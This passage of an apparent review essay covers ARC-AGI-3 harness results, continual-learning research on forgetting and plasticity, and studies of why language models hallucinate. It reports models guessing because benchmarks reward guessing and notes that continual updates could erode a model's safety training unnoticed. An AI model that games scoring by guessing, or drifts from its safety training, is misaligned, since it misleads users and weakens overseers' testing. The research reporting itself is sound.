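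Training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 could also explain some of the improvement, because it would raise scores without any general gain in reasoning. The foundation thinks similar training raised scores on its earlier puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt hadn't mentioned colours or ARC-AGI. Such training would affect the comparison between models much more than the comparison between harnesses, where the model is the same.

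The gap between harnesses partly reflects poor note-taking as well as memory, because the standard harness lets models keep notes. A model that wrote down every useful inference would lose little when its private reasoning was removed, but taking such notes requires judging what will matter later. Training may also contribute to the gap, since OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept and the standard harness removes it. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% suggests that a model can do quite well from notes alone, though Claude may instead be quicker at working out each game again.

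### Which harness is the fair one?

The harness added 37 points to the score, which partly supports the sceptical reading in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). But the harness contains no knowledge of the games. It returns the model's own thoughts to it and shortens its history, and the model still has to discover the rules and plan the moves.

Models in the standard harness had the same information as people only at the start of a game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* stresses that neither had an advantage, because both got the same instructions and list of available actions. But after the first move, people kept all their thoughts, while the models kept only their notes. The adapter is therefore fairer for comparing models with people, but the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because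 every model gets the same treatment.

The foundation had good reason to be wary of harnesses, because some of what looks like a model's ability can be the ingenuity of the people who built the software around it. In early tests, it hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another, the score was 0% with and without the harness.

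### Harnesses that supply a strategy

Schema, a harness from the company Impossible Research and two universities, does much more than keep a model's history. It has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. Zeng, Wang and colleagues compare this to how a physicist works. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reports scores of about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

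These scores are self-reported, and the procedure biases them upward. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a stronger model or a higher effort setting and kept the better result. Public games are also weak evidence because a harness's designers can study them beforehand. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

GPT-5.6 Sol has played the same 25 games with three harnesses. It scored 13.3% with the standard harness, 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and a compacted history, and about 95% with Schema. Restoring its memory accounts for 25 of the roughly 82 points gained. The other 57 or so came from Schema's additions, including the strategy and the means to carry it out, and repeated attempts probably contributed too. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore seems to have had more reasoning ability than its 38.3% score suggested, but to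 have needed help applying it.

However, a model with a full history and the ability to run code may come up with the physicist's method without being told it. PRO-LONG, whose paper won first place in the foundation's 2026 contest, gives a model the complete record of what it saw and did and lets it search that record with code. Strands Agents, whose developers based their own harness on PRO-LONG, reports that this method scored about as well as Schema while using between a sixth and a quarter as many billed tokens. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent whose instructions described only the controls wrote programs to read the record, reconstruct the state of the game and simulate it.

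Code gives a model more than memory, however. The model can try out moves in a simulator without having them count, and it can search every line of its history. People in the human tests had neither a simulator nor a search tool. It is fair to credit PRO-LONG's success to the complete history and the tools together, since the history is far too long for the model to read in full at every turn.

A harness with memory doesn't guarantee a high score either. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system in which a model stores memories, writes reusable skills, runs subagents and rewrites its own instructions. The system had done well on Pokémon, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists it at 20.5% on the public games in June. By late August, Bedi's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (2026) had reported a perfect score from an agent running GPT-5.6. Differences in the models, the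 tools and the designers' experience of the games make it impossible to attribute the gap between these scores to memory.

### Learning from files alone

The foundation's contest is a stricter test of how much an agent can learn without changing its weights, because entries run without internet access and on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-source model that Frieder compressed to fit on a single graphics card. The agent tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves. It then saves the confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts to files, which remain available when the context window fills up and a new one begins.

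This system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, and it learned about each game only through its context and its own files. So a model can discover unfamiliar rules and use them efficiently without updating its weights during play. This somewhat supports the view that developers can supply a missing memory from outside the model.

But Frieder concludes that the result came from many choices of design, training and engineering, and that no single component, including the files, explains it. One of the two submissions he selected used weights trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, on recordings of the system's earlier runs. The agent also followed a procedure designed for games of this kind. Without a test of the same system with only the files removed, nobody can tell how many of the 75.56 points came from them.

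### Memory that ends with the game

The foundation designed each game so that a person could finish it in about 20 minutes, and most take only a few minutes. Whatever the provider adapter keeps lasts for only one game. This is closer to remembering earlier moves in a chess match than to remembering a colleague's advice a month later. The ten-ability battery tests memory storage by measuring recall after at least two days, so a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't earn any points for it.

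Most of these agents had no way to carry anything from one game to another. The agent in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* could write only in the current game's folder and couldn't see the files of any other game. It condensed 2,416 memory entries into 106, but those were lessons about whichever game it was playing at the time.

*Continual-ARC* (2026) tested whether keeping notes from one game to the next helps a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the best open-weight models, played a series of games in Prime Agent, a harness that carries histories, memories and skills from one run to another. The control was the same harness with its memory wiped. Keeping this material did not measurably reduce the agent's effort, either during the series or on the tests afterwards, and explicitly asking it to store things made no difference. New ARC-AGI-3 games showed a hint of a benefit,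 but it disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers tried only lightweight methods on these games, because testing everything would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a better memory system might do more. So far, keeping its history makes a model much better at the game it is playing, but there is little evidence that it helps with the next one.

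## Can a model go on learning after it has been trained?

The agent in *Continual-ARC* carried notes from game to game, but its weights never changed. Practising a skill slightly changes a person's brain, and the closest equivalent for a language model would be to adjust its weights as it works. No widely used model is known to adjust its weights based on what it learns from an individual user. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a blog post of 27 October 2026, still describes deployed models as "largely static".

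The closest commercial example is probably Cursor Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. A second 2026 paper titled *Position*, this one about reinforcement learning in deployed products, puts Cursor Tab's cycle of release and retraining at 1.5 to 2 hours. But the developers train a single model for everyone on feedback from many users, so it doesn't adapt to each programmer's project.

### How learning one thing can erase another

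After each training example, the program nudges the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. Take a network with only two weights, one for coffee and one for cake, which predicts the price of an order by adding up the weights of the items in it. For each item in the order, the rule is

new weight = old weight − ½ × (predicted price − true price)

Both weights start at 0. The first order is a coffee and a cake for $6. The prediction is $6 too low, so both weights rise to 3, and the network now predicts this price correctly. The next order is a coffee alone for $2. The network predicts $3, so the coffee weight falls to 2.5, and the prediction for a coffee and a cake falls to $5.50. After a few more orders of coffee alone, the coffee weight is close to 2, and the network predicts about $5 for a coffee and a cake instead of $6.

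A $2 coffee and a $4 cake fit both orders, but nothing raised the cake weight while the network trained on coffee alone. When a network loses much of its earlier learning this way, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Language models are particularly at risk because most of their weights contribute to many skills at once.

To measure forgetting, researchers train a model on several tasks in order and test it on all of them after each stage. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, using tasks in tool use, then company finance, then biology. One of the eight methods it compared, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights. GEPA raised performance on the finance questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. So a model with fixed weights can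 also forget if new instructions replace the old ones.

Only one method, SDFT, finished at or above the model's starting score on all three tasks. It updates all the weights but penalises the model for drifting from the predictions of its previous version, which acts as a teacher. The researchers also tested whether models could replace outdated facts, using changes in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Methods like SDFT struggled on this test because protecting old knowledge also preserves outdated facts. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers, did better with changed facts but was sensitive to noise in the rewards.

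Forgetting may be less of a problem in large models. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that developers already train language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. Wider networks forget less, partly because the changes that different tasks require overlap less. Knowledge that seems lost also often survives inside the network, and retraining the last layers can recover it. This is a good argument about a few large, carefully planned stages, but a model that learned from every conversation would go through thousands of small, unbalanced ones.

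### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reported the best-known evidence in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They turned a large collection of labelled photographs into a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. The tasks didn't get harder over time. Networks got up to 88% right on the early ones, but by the 2,000th, networks trained in the ordinary way did little better than a linear network, and sometimes did worse. A linear network can only multiply its inputs by weights and add the results.

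The same thing happened to a simulated ant-like robot that was learning to walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, though the task had not changed. After 20 million steps it failed every time.

Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside networks that had lost plasticity. The weights had grown, which tends to slow learning. Many of the units, the network's artificial neurons, had come to do much the same job. Others had gone dead, meaning they output zero whatever the input. Training can't revive a dead unit, because no error signal passes back through it. In one experiment with handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks.

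Their remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual but also restarts a few of its least useful units. At each step, it updates a usefulness score for every unit:

usefulness = 0.99 × old usefulness + 0.01 × size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

A restarted unit gets random incoming weights, as at the beginning of training, and outgoing weights of zero, so it can't disturb what the network already does. The method then waits a while before it can restart the unit again, so that the unit has time to become useful. In a layer of 512 units, the method restarted about one unit every 200 updates.

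The researchers tested the method on a network that learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five at a time. With ordinary training, the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100, but continual backpropagation eliminated the gap. The paper's abstract makes a claim slightly stronger than its results support, that only methods that keep injecting variety can maintain plasticity indefinitely. Simply penalising large weights kept the photograph network improving for at least 5,000 tasks, though this worked less well on the digits.

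Nobody has shown that large language models lose plasticity in the same way. Dohare and colleagues did not test one because one training run can cost millions of dollars. They found that some popular training techniques, including forms of normalisation (rescaling the signals inside a network), made the problem worse. But *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says layer normalisation, the kind language models commonly use, can substantially reduce the problem.

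### Cost and safety testing

Even a method that avoided both problems would be expensive if each user needed a separate copy of the model. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so copies for a million users would take up 16 petabytes, and the largest models are far bigger. At present, one copy can serve many users at the same time.

Continued learning would also make safety testing harder. A company can test a frozen model for months and then release that same model. If each user's copy changed every day, the company would have tested a model that nobody was using. Chan warns in the conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that stays the same.

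*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes two ways a safe model could become unsafe. A malicious user could feed it harmful examples, or it could lose its safety training by accident. The second is a case of catastrophic forgetting in which the model forgets when to refuse. Users might not notice, since the model could meanwhile be improving at their tasks.

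Testing would therefore have to check for damage as well as progress. *Thomson* (2026), a report on further training of an existing model for professional work, says such testing has to establish what changed from the starting version, in general abilities and safety as well as in the legal and research tasks the training was for. A company might test a few releases a year this way, but hardly a million personal copies every night.

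Keeping notes outside the model avoids much of this trouble. A company can correct or delete a note without retraining the model, as *RADE* (2026) points out, whereas information stored in the weights may be spread over millions of numbers. *RADE* concludes that models shouldn't learn everything through their weights. That is sensible for facts such as a user's address or a project deadline, but it leaves open how a model should learn a skill.

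### Small modules, old data and temporary updates

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes further training less expensive by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small module beside them. Many of a model's weights are in large square tables, and a table with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA adds the product of two narrow tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together have only 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. A developer trains the module on new material and can later remove or replace it.

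This greatly reduces the storage that personal updates need, but it doesn't prevent forgetting. The module changes its layer's output for old tasks as well as new ones, and *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) says that repeated updates of this kind often cause catastrophic forgetting. Keeping a separate module for each task would avoid the interference, but then the system has to choose the right module, and what it learns for one task can't easily build on what it learned for another.

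Replay addresses forgetting more directly by mixing old examples with the new ones. If the coffee-and-cake network alternates between its two orders, the weights move towards $2 and $4 and it gets both right. However, the store of old examples keeps growing. Replay also does not guarantee that a network will stay able to learn. In the test with 100 kinds of object, the network kept training on all the earlier kinds, which is replay in its most complete form, and it still finished 5% behind.

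Test-time training updates some of a model's weights while it works on a problem. For example, the model might train briefly on a puzzle's worked examples before attempting the puzzle. Behrouz and colleagues compared several methods on eight grid puzzles from the ARC series, using a model with 1 billion weights. The model solved none of them by reading the examples in its context window, and test-time training raised its success rate to 10%.

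A model can get better at one problem this way without remembering anything afterwards. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* included in its comparison a version in which the weights return to their previous values after each input. The model showed no steady improvement across the paper's three tasks.

### Google's nested learning and sleep

In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Google researchers Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) proposed treating a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In an ordinary language model, attention responds to every new token but keeps nothing after the session, while the layers that hold most of the model's long-term knowledge stay fixed. Their experimental design, Hope, adds a chain of blocks that update at speeds between these two extremes. Each block collects changes based on its recent input and applies them at its own interval,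 for example every 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 steps. Blocks that update more often pick up new material faster but keep it for less time.

This slows forgetting but doesn't stop it. The full paper, *Nested Learning* (2025), calls forgetting "a natural consequence of compression", because a network of limited size has to lose something to make room. The sleep framework, by some of the same researchers, is meant to provide that room. The model alternates between waking periods, when it takes in new text, and sleep, when it takes in little or none and reworks what it already has.

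Updating a fast block would overwrite some of what it holds, so the training program first computes the new weights without applying them. It adds a small LoRA-style module to the next slower block, freezes everything else, and trains the module until the model with the new weights behaves much like the model with the old ones. Then it applies the update and removes any modules that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block.

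In the next stage, which the researchers call dreaming, the model writes practice texts about the new material while a randomly chosen part of the network is switched on to bring in unrelated knowledge. A separate copy of the model trains on each text that passes a first selection. If the copy's answers improve, the original is rewarded for that text, so it gradually learns to write more useful ones. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for reviews of stored notes, which have little in common with this process.

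Behrouz and colleagues tested this by training a model on encyclopedia passages and then asking it questions about them without showing it the passages again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. SEAL is an earlier method in which a model also writes its own study material.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary training on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 |
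| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Full sleep method | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Ordinary training achieved almost nothing, so showing a model the text is evidently not enough to get a fact into its weights. Most of the improvement came from dreaming, which added 13 points for a single passage and 10 points for 200 passages. The full method beat SEAL by only two or three points, and more than half of its answers were still wrong, although the passages contained the correct ones.

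The best evidence about forgetting comes from a translation test with Manchu and Kalamang, two languages new to the model. When the model learned them one after the other, learning from context alone lost most of its benefit. Hope with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model forgot so much of at least one language that it did worse than when it learned from context.

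On the ARC puzzles, the sleep method scored 80% and SEAL 72.5%, but there were only eight puzzles, so the difference is less than one puzzle. The researchers also removed puzzles that the model couldn't solve under standard settings. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, sleep raised the average score of an 8-billion-weight model from 61.4% to 64.8%, while the best alternative reached 63.1%. The added modules accounted for about one point of sleep's 3.4-point gain.

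These are respectable results for small models, the largest of which had 8 billion weights, but they are weak evidence about how a frontier model would learn from a year on the job. The 200 passages went into one training run rather than 200 successive nightly runs, and the paper's mathematics scores measure improvement through practice, not memory of anything that happened to the model.

### Sutton and Javed's case

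Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that "all learning is continual". He thinks the field has the problem backwards, because the decision to build a system that stops learning is what needs explaining. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton had left John Carmack's company Keen to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build it.

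Their main argument rests on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator inside it. Whatever an agent believes about the world is therefore an approximation, and one that works in one place or year will fail in another. No training phase, however long, can prepare an agent for everything, so it has to keep correcting itself.

I find this convincing, but it doesn't settle where the corrections should be stored. A model that learns of a change from text in its context window, or from a note it retrieves, has also corrected its approximation. To show that the weights must change, Sutton and Javed would also need to show that a model can't keep enough of what it learns from experience in notes and context, or can't turn it into skill that way.

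In their proposed design, which Sutton set out in a talk called *The Oak Architecture*, every component keeps learning. The system also learns a separate step size for each weight, which controls how fast that weight changes. In principle this could limit forgetting, because weights that matter to old skills could change slowly while others change quickly.

Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but the *Nature* paper he co-authored doesn't show this. It treats forgetting and loss of plasticity as different problems, and in the test with 100 kinds of object, the researchers kept training on the old kinds so that forgetting would not affect the result. Restarting only the least useful units may well protect old knowledge, but they did not measure how much the networks remembered without further training on it. They did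 show that loss of plasticity is curable in small networks for vision and control.

Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", but the sleep framework got most of its gains on new facts from text that the model wrote itself. This is evidence against rejecting all synthetic data. It is weaker evidence about learning from experience, because the model was reworking passages that people had written, while Sutton and Javed want agents to learn from the results of their own actions.

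### Is a long context enough?

The opposing view is that a model can learn what it needs while it works, without lasting changes to its weights, and that new releases can supply the rest. Khoja and Hiscott quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in August 2025 that "models learn within the context" and that developers might train a model to specialise in this. In the same remarks he suggested that a model could also update its weights during the context. He argued that several ideas close to existing ones might work.

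ARC-AGI-3 supports this view, since GPT-6.2 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games with its weights fixed. The year's mathematics also supports it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that a model can have new insights in a new field even though a mathematician may learn that field more efficiently.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models improve over a series of related tasks. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels, such as "vrf" for whether a purchase was verified, and prices that are in cents for some products and dollars for others. The agent scores higher when it needs fewer searches, so it helps to remember how the database works. Halfway through, a reorganisation of the database makes some of that knowledge out of date. The other series include forecasting disease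 outbreaks, fixing software and playing games against opponents whose habits the agent can learn.

The researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has captured 15 of the 60 points available, a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. ACE, a system that maintains a written playbook, gained 8.6% and cost more than any other system. A common failure was to settle on a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback.

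So plain context beat the special memory systems but achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. The true shortfall may be smaller, because perhaps no learner could reach the maximum score from the evidence available. The models also date from the first half of 2026, and the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores since then suggests that newer ones would do better.

Frequent retraining can add recent public knowledge to each release, such as the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture. But a new release won't contain information about how one company's database works unless the company's records go into the training data, and many companies would refuse to allow that. For private knowledge, the options are context, notes and some form of personal weight update.

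Google Research praises what models can learn from context, but says that deployed models still can't acquire lasting capabilities. Chan suggests that learning from context and learning by updating weights could help each other. A model that can tell from context which task it is doing could direct an update to the weights that matter for that task, and so forget less.

### What each side expects

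In the introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel summarizes Sutton's prediction that no amount of scaling will let language models learn on the job, and that a new design that can do so, with no separate training phase, will make them obsolete. If Sutton is right, the fourth premise of the missing-parts view is wrong, because developers could not add continual learning to models of the present kind and would have to start again.

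On the opposing view, models with fixed weights should keep improving at long series of related jobs as they get better at using context and notes. Developers might still add weight updates to language models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* considers it possible that a system would write notes about its experience, retrieve them when needed, and later train them into its weights. It says that expense and technical difficulty often stop developers from combining these methods, and that both should ease as smaller models become more capable. It also allows that developers may need to remove the boundary between context and weights, which would be a much bigger change.

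The gain measure in *Continual Learning Bench* could help decide between them. If new models with fixed weights rise well above 25%, the case for a fresh start weakens. If they stop improving while a system that updates its weights goes much higher from the same starting ability, Sutton and Javed will have the evidence they now lack. None of the systems Asawa and colleagues tested changed its model's weights.

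## Why do language models state false things?

Continual learning would give a model new facts, but it wouldn't stop the model from making facts up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

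The model could have answered "I don't know" whether it had never learned the date or had failed to recall it. So an explanation of false statements has to cover both why models lack the right answer and why they guess instead of abstaining.

### Facts the model never learned

A language model can repeat errors in its training text, or statements that have since gone out of date, as in Cook's exchange with Claude about the Jacobian conjecture. But Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that a base model, one that has only learned to predict text, would make things up even if all its training text were true and the world never changed. Their argument covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, such as their example of what somebody called Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday.

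A base model imitates its training text, including how often that text mentions something new. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species on her list. By a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that her next bird will be a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the facts in a large body of text appear only once, about 20% of the facts in any further text will be new. A model that imitates the text well will therefore make unfamiliar claims about 20% of the time. Nearly all of these claims will be false, because the model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and on a subject such as what someone ate for lunch, far more false claims are possible than true ones.

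The number of facts a model has seen only once matters because it gives an estimate of how many facts the model has never seen. The model may still remember perfectly the facts it has seen once.

Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if it matches the frequencies of its training text in this way, whereas the word usually concerns a model's confidence in its answers. Their result also assumes, among other things, that no unseen fact is much more likely to come up than the others. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without an assumption of this kind, the error term grows with the amount of training text until the bound guarantees nothing.

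### Judging statements and writing them

Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to other kinds of error, and *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Their main idea is that writing true statements is in a sense harder than recognising them, because a writer has to avoid every false statement it might have made. If a model can't tell true statements from false ones, it will write false ones.

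To make this exact, suppose there are v true statements and f false ones that a model might plausibly make. We can use the model as a judge by saying that it accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/f, and rejects the rest. We then test it on a mixture. Half of the mixture is true statements, each appearing as often as it does in real text, and the other half is false statements picked at random. If the model misjudges a share m of the mixture, then the share e of its own statements that are false satisfies

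e ≥ 2m − v/f − δ

The term v/f is usually tiny, because there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of real text that the model accepts and the share of its own output that it accepts. Training a model to predict text tends to make δ small.

For a single person whose birthday the model has never seen, one date is true and 364 are false. With no information, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It is right about the false half of the mixture and wrong about the true half, so m is ½. It accepts nothing in real text or in its own output, so δ is zero. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

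The proof treats accepted and rejected statements separately. Each false statement that the model accepts adds 1/(2f) to m, but the model also makes that statement with a probability above 1/f, which adds at least twice as much to e. If the true statements that the model rejects make up 30% of real text, they add 15 percentage points to m, because true statements are only half of the mixture. A well-calibrated model will also reject about 30% of its own output. Rejected statements that are true can make up at most v/f of all its output, since there are only v true statements and each rejected one has a probability of 1/f or less. The rest of the rejected output is false, so e is again about twice m.

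For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that uses the share s of training examples whose fact appears only once, which they call the singleton rate. With N training examples and f wrong answers to each question, a base model's error rate satisfies, with at least 99% probability,

e ≥ s − 2/f − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in a billion examples. The second term, 2/364, and the third are each about 0.5%, so a calibrated base model will get at least 19% of birthdays wrong, and we should expect about 20%. With a million examples, the third term rises to nearly 12% and the lower bound falls to about 8%. The researchers also show that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to roughly s, so the bound is close to exact for large N.

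The bound holds even if "I don't know" appears often in the training text. A base model learns to produce the phrase about as often as it appears there, but that doesn't ensure the model will produce it whenever it lacks the answer.

The bound fits some familiar behaviour, such as models rarely getting a country's capital wrong. Every capital appears many times in their training text, so the singleton rate is zero. The bound fits invented references much less well. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most papers and books appear in several places and their singleton rate should be low. Yet made-up references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the network, which stores titles less reliably than a database would.

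### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model fails on facts that its weights contain. The researchers, from Google Research and the Technion in Israel, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers showed it the article up to the word before the answer. The model either completed the sentence or answered a question that replaced the sentence. This recreated the context in which the fact probably first appeared in its training. The model had to answer immediately, without step-by-step reasoning, so that it couldn't infer the answer from other stored facts. The researchers counted the fact as stored if, over eight tries, the model was right more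 than half of the time in either form.

They then took the article away and asked four questions about the same fact. Two followed the article's direction (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). To count as knowing the fact, a model had to be right more than half the time on all four.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that a model couldn't recall directly, which left 11% to 12% out of reach. It helped most where direct recall was worst, as these percentages of stored facts show:

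| Model and type of question | Recalled at once | Recalled with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, facts from popular pages | 85 | 96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, facts from rarely visited pages | 63 | 83 |
| GPT-5, questions in the article's direction | 83 | 95 |
| GPT-5, reversed questions | 74 | 93 |

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages, so its trouble was mostly with recalling them. Recall also seems to explain the difficulty with reversed questions, because the models found them no harder than the others when they could choose from four possible answers. They could recognise "Oasis" as the right answer but couldn't always produce it.

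Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if the model passes all four of the others. But GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of its stored facts even on questions in the article's direction, so strict marking doesn't explain the whole gap. A more serious limitation is that developers almost certainly train their models on Wikipedia, and many of its facts also appear elsewhere. The figure of 95% to 98% is therefore weak evidence about facts that appear only in one obituary or in the minutes of a town meeting. Kalai and colleagues' bound applies to facts of that kind, so the two results don't conflict.

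Larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them better. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model hadn't stored fell from 85% with 1 billion weights to 23% with 27 billion. The share that it had stored but couldn't recall grew, reaching a third even with reasoning.

When recall failed, the models usually said something false. Fewer than 5% of all their responses were abstentions, partly correct answers or answers that the graders couldn't check. But the researchers had asked for only the answer, which probably discouraged the models from admitting ignorance.

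### Reasoning can improve factual accuracy

Reasoning helps even with questions that require no deduction, such as where Oasis first played. In the models designed to reason, it made the answers to each question more consistently correct. This suggests that it doesn't help by producing a wider variety of answers, which would make them less consistent. Calderon and colleagues think models rarely deduce the answer from other facts, because each question concerns a single fact, and because reasoning led to correct answers for at most 20% of the facts that a model hadn't stored.

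Their preferred explanation is that reasoning helps the model find what it has stored, much as people sometimes remember a name by thinking about where they heard it. The evidence is indirect. Deduction would also work less well where the model had stored less, because it needs stored facts to start from.

On either explanation, reasoning and factual reliability overlap, because a model that reasons better can become more accurate about facts without any new information. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons. Letter counting is a simpler example. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The model receives the word as four tokens rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

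This supports the missing-parts view in one respect: if reasoning keeps improving, part of the factual gap should close without a separate invention. But it also means that the hallucination score, which the ten-ability battery counts under memory retrieval, would partly reflect how well a model reasons. A high rate of factual error would then be weaker evidence that models already reason at a human level and lack only factual reliability.

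Reasoning doesn't always help. It is slow and takes a lot of compute, and to use it selectively, a model needs some way to detect when its first answer is unreliable. Calderon and colleagues also warn that relying on inferred rather than stored answers may encourage hallucination, and they cite other studies in which reasoning made hallucination more common.

### Why models guess

Developers train base models further before users talk to them, and this training can teach a model to abstain from answering. It can also make the model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. On one multiple-choice test, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

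Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining guessing to how people grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so always guessing maximizes its score. A random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 times, so on 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses will score about three points more than one that abstains, and it will make about 997 false statements.

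A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. Answering pays on average if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

The two terms in pt cancel, which leaves p > t, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives it as 2, which the *Nature* version corrects.) At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points. At 70%, it is −0.2 points, so the model should abstain.

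Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, gave a little. They then showed how this can discourage developers from fixing the problem. They had four models answer SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts, and added a simple check. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Here are the average scores, out of a maximum of 100:

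| Model | No penalty | No penalty, with check | One point off per error | One point off, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

The check cut Gemini's wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, but it also removed some correct answers. For all four models, a company would reject the check if it judged by accuracy but adopt it if it took a point off for each error.

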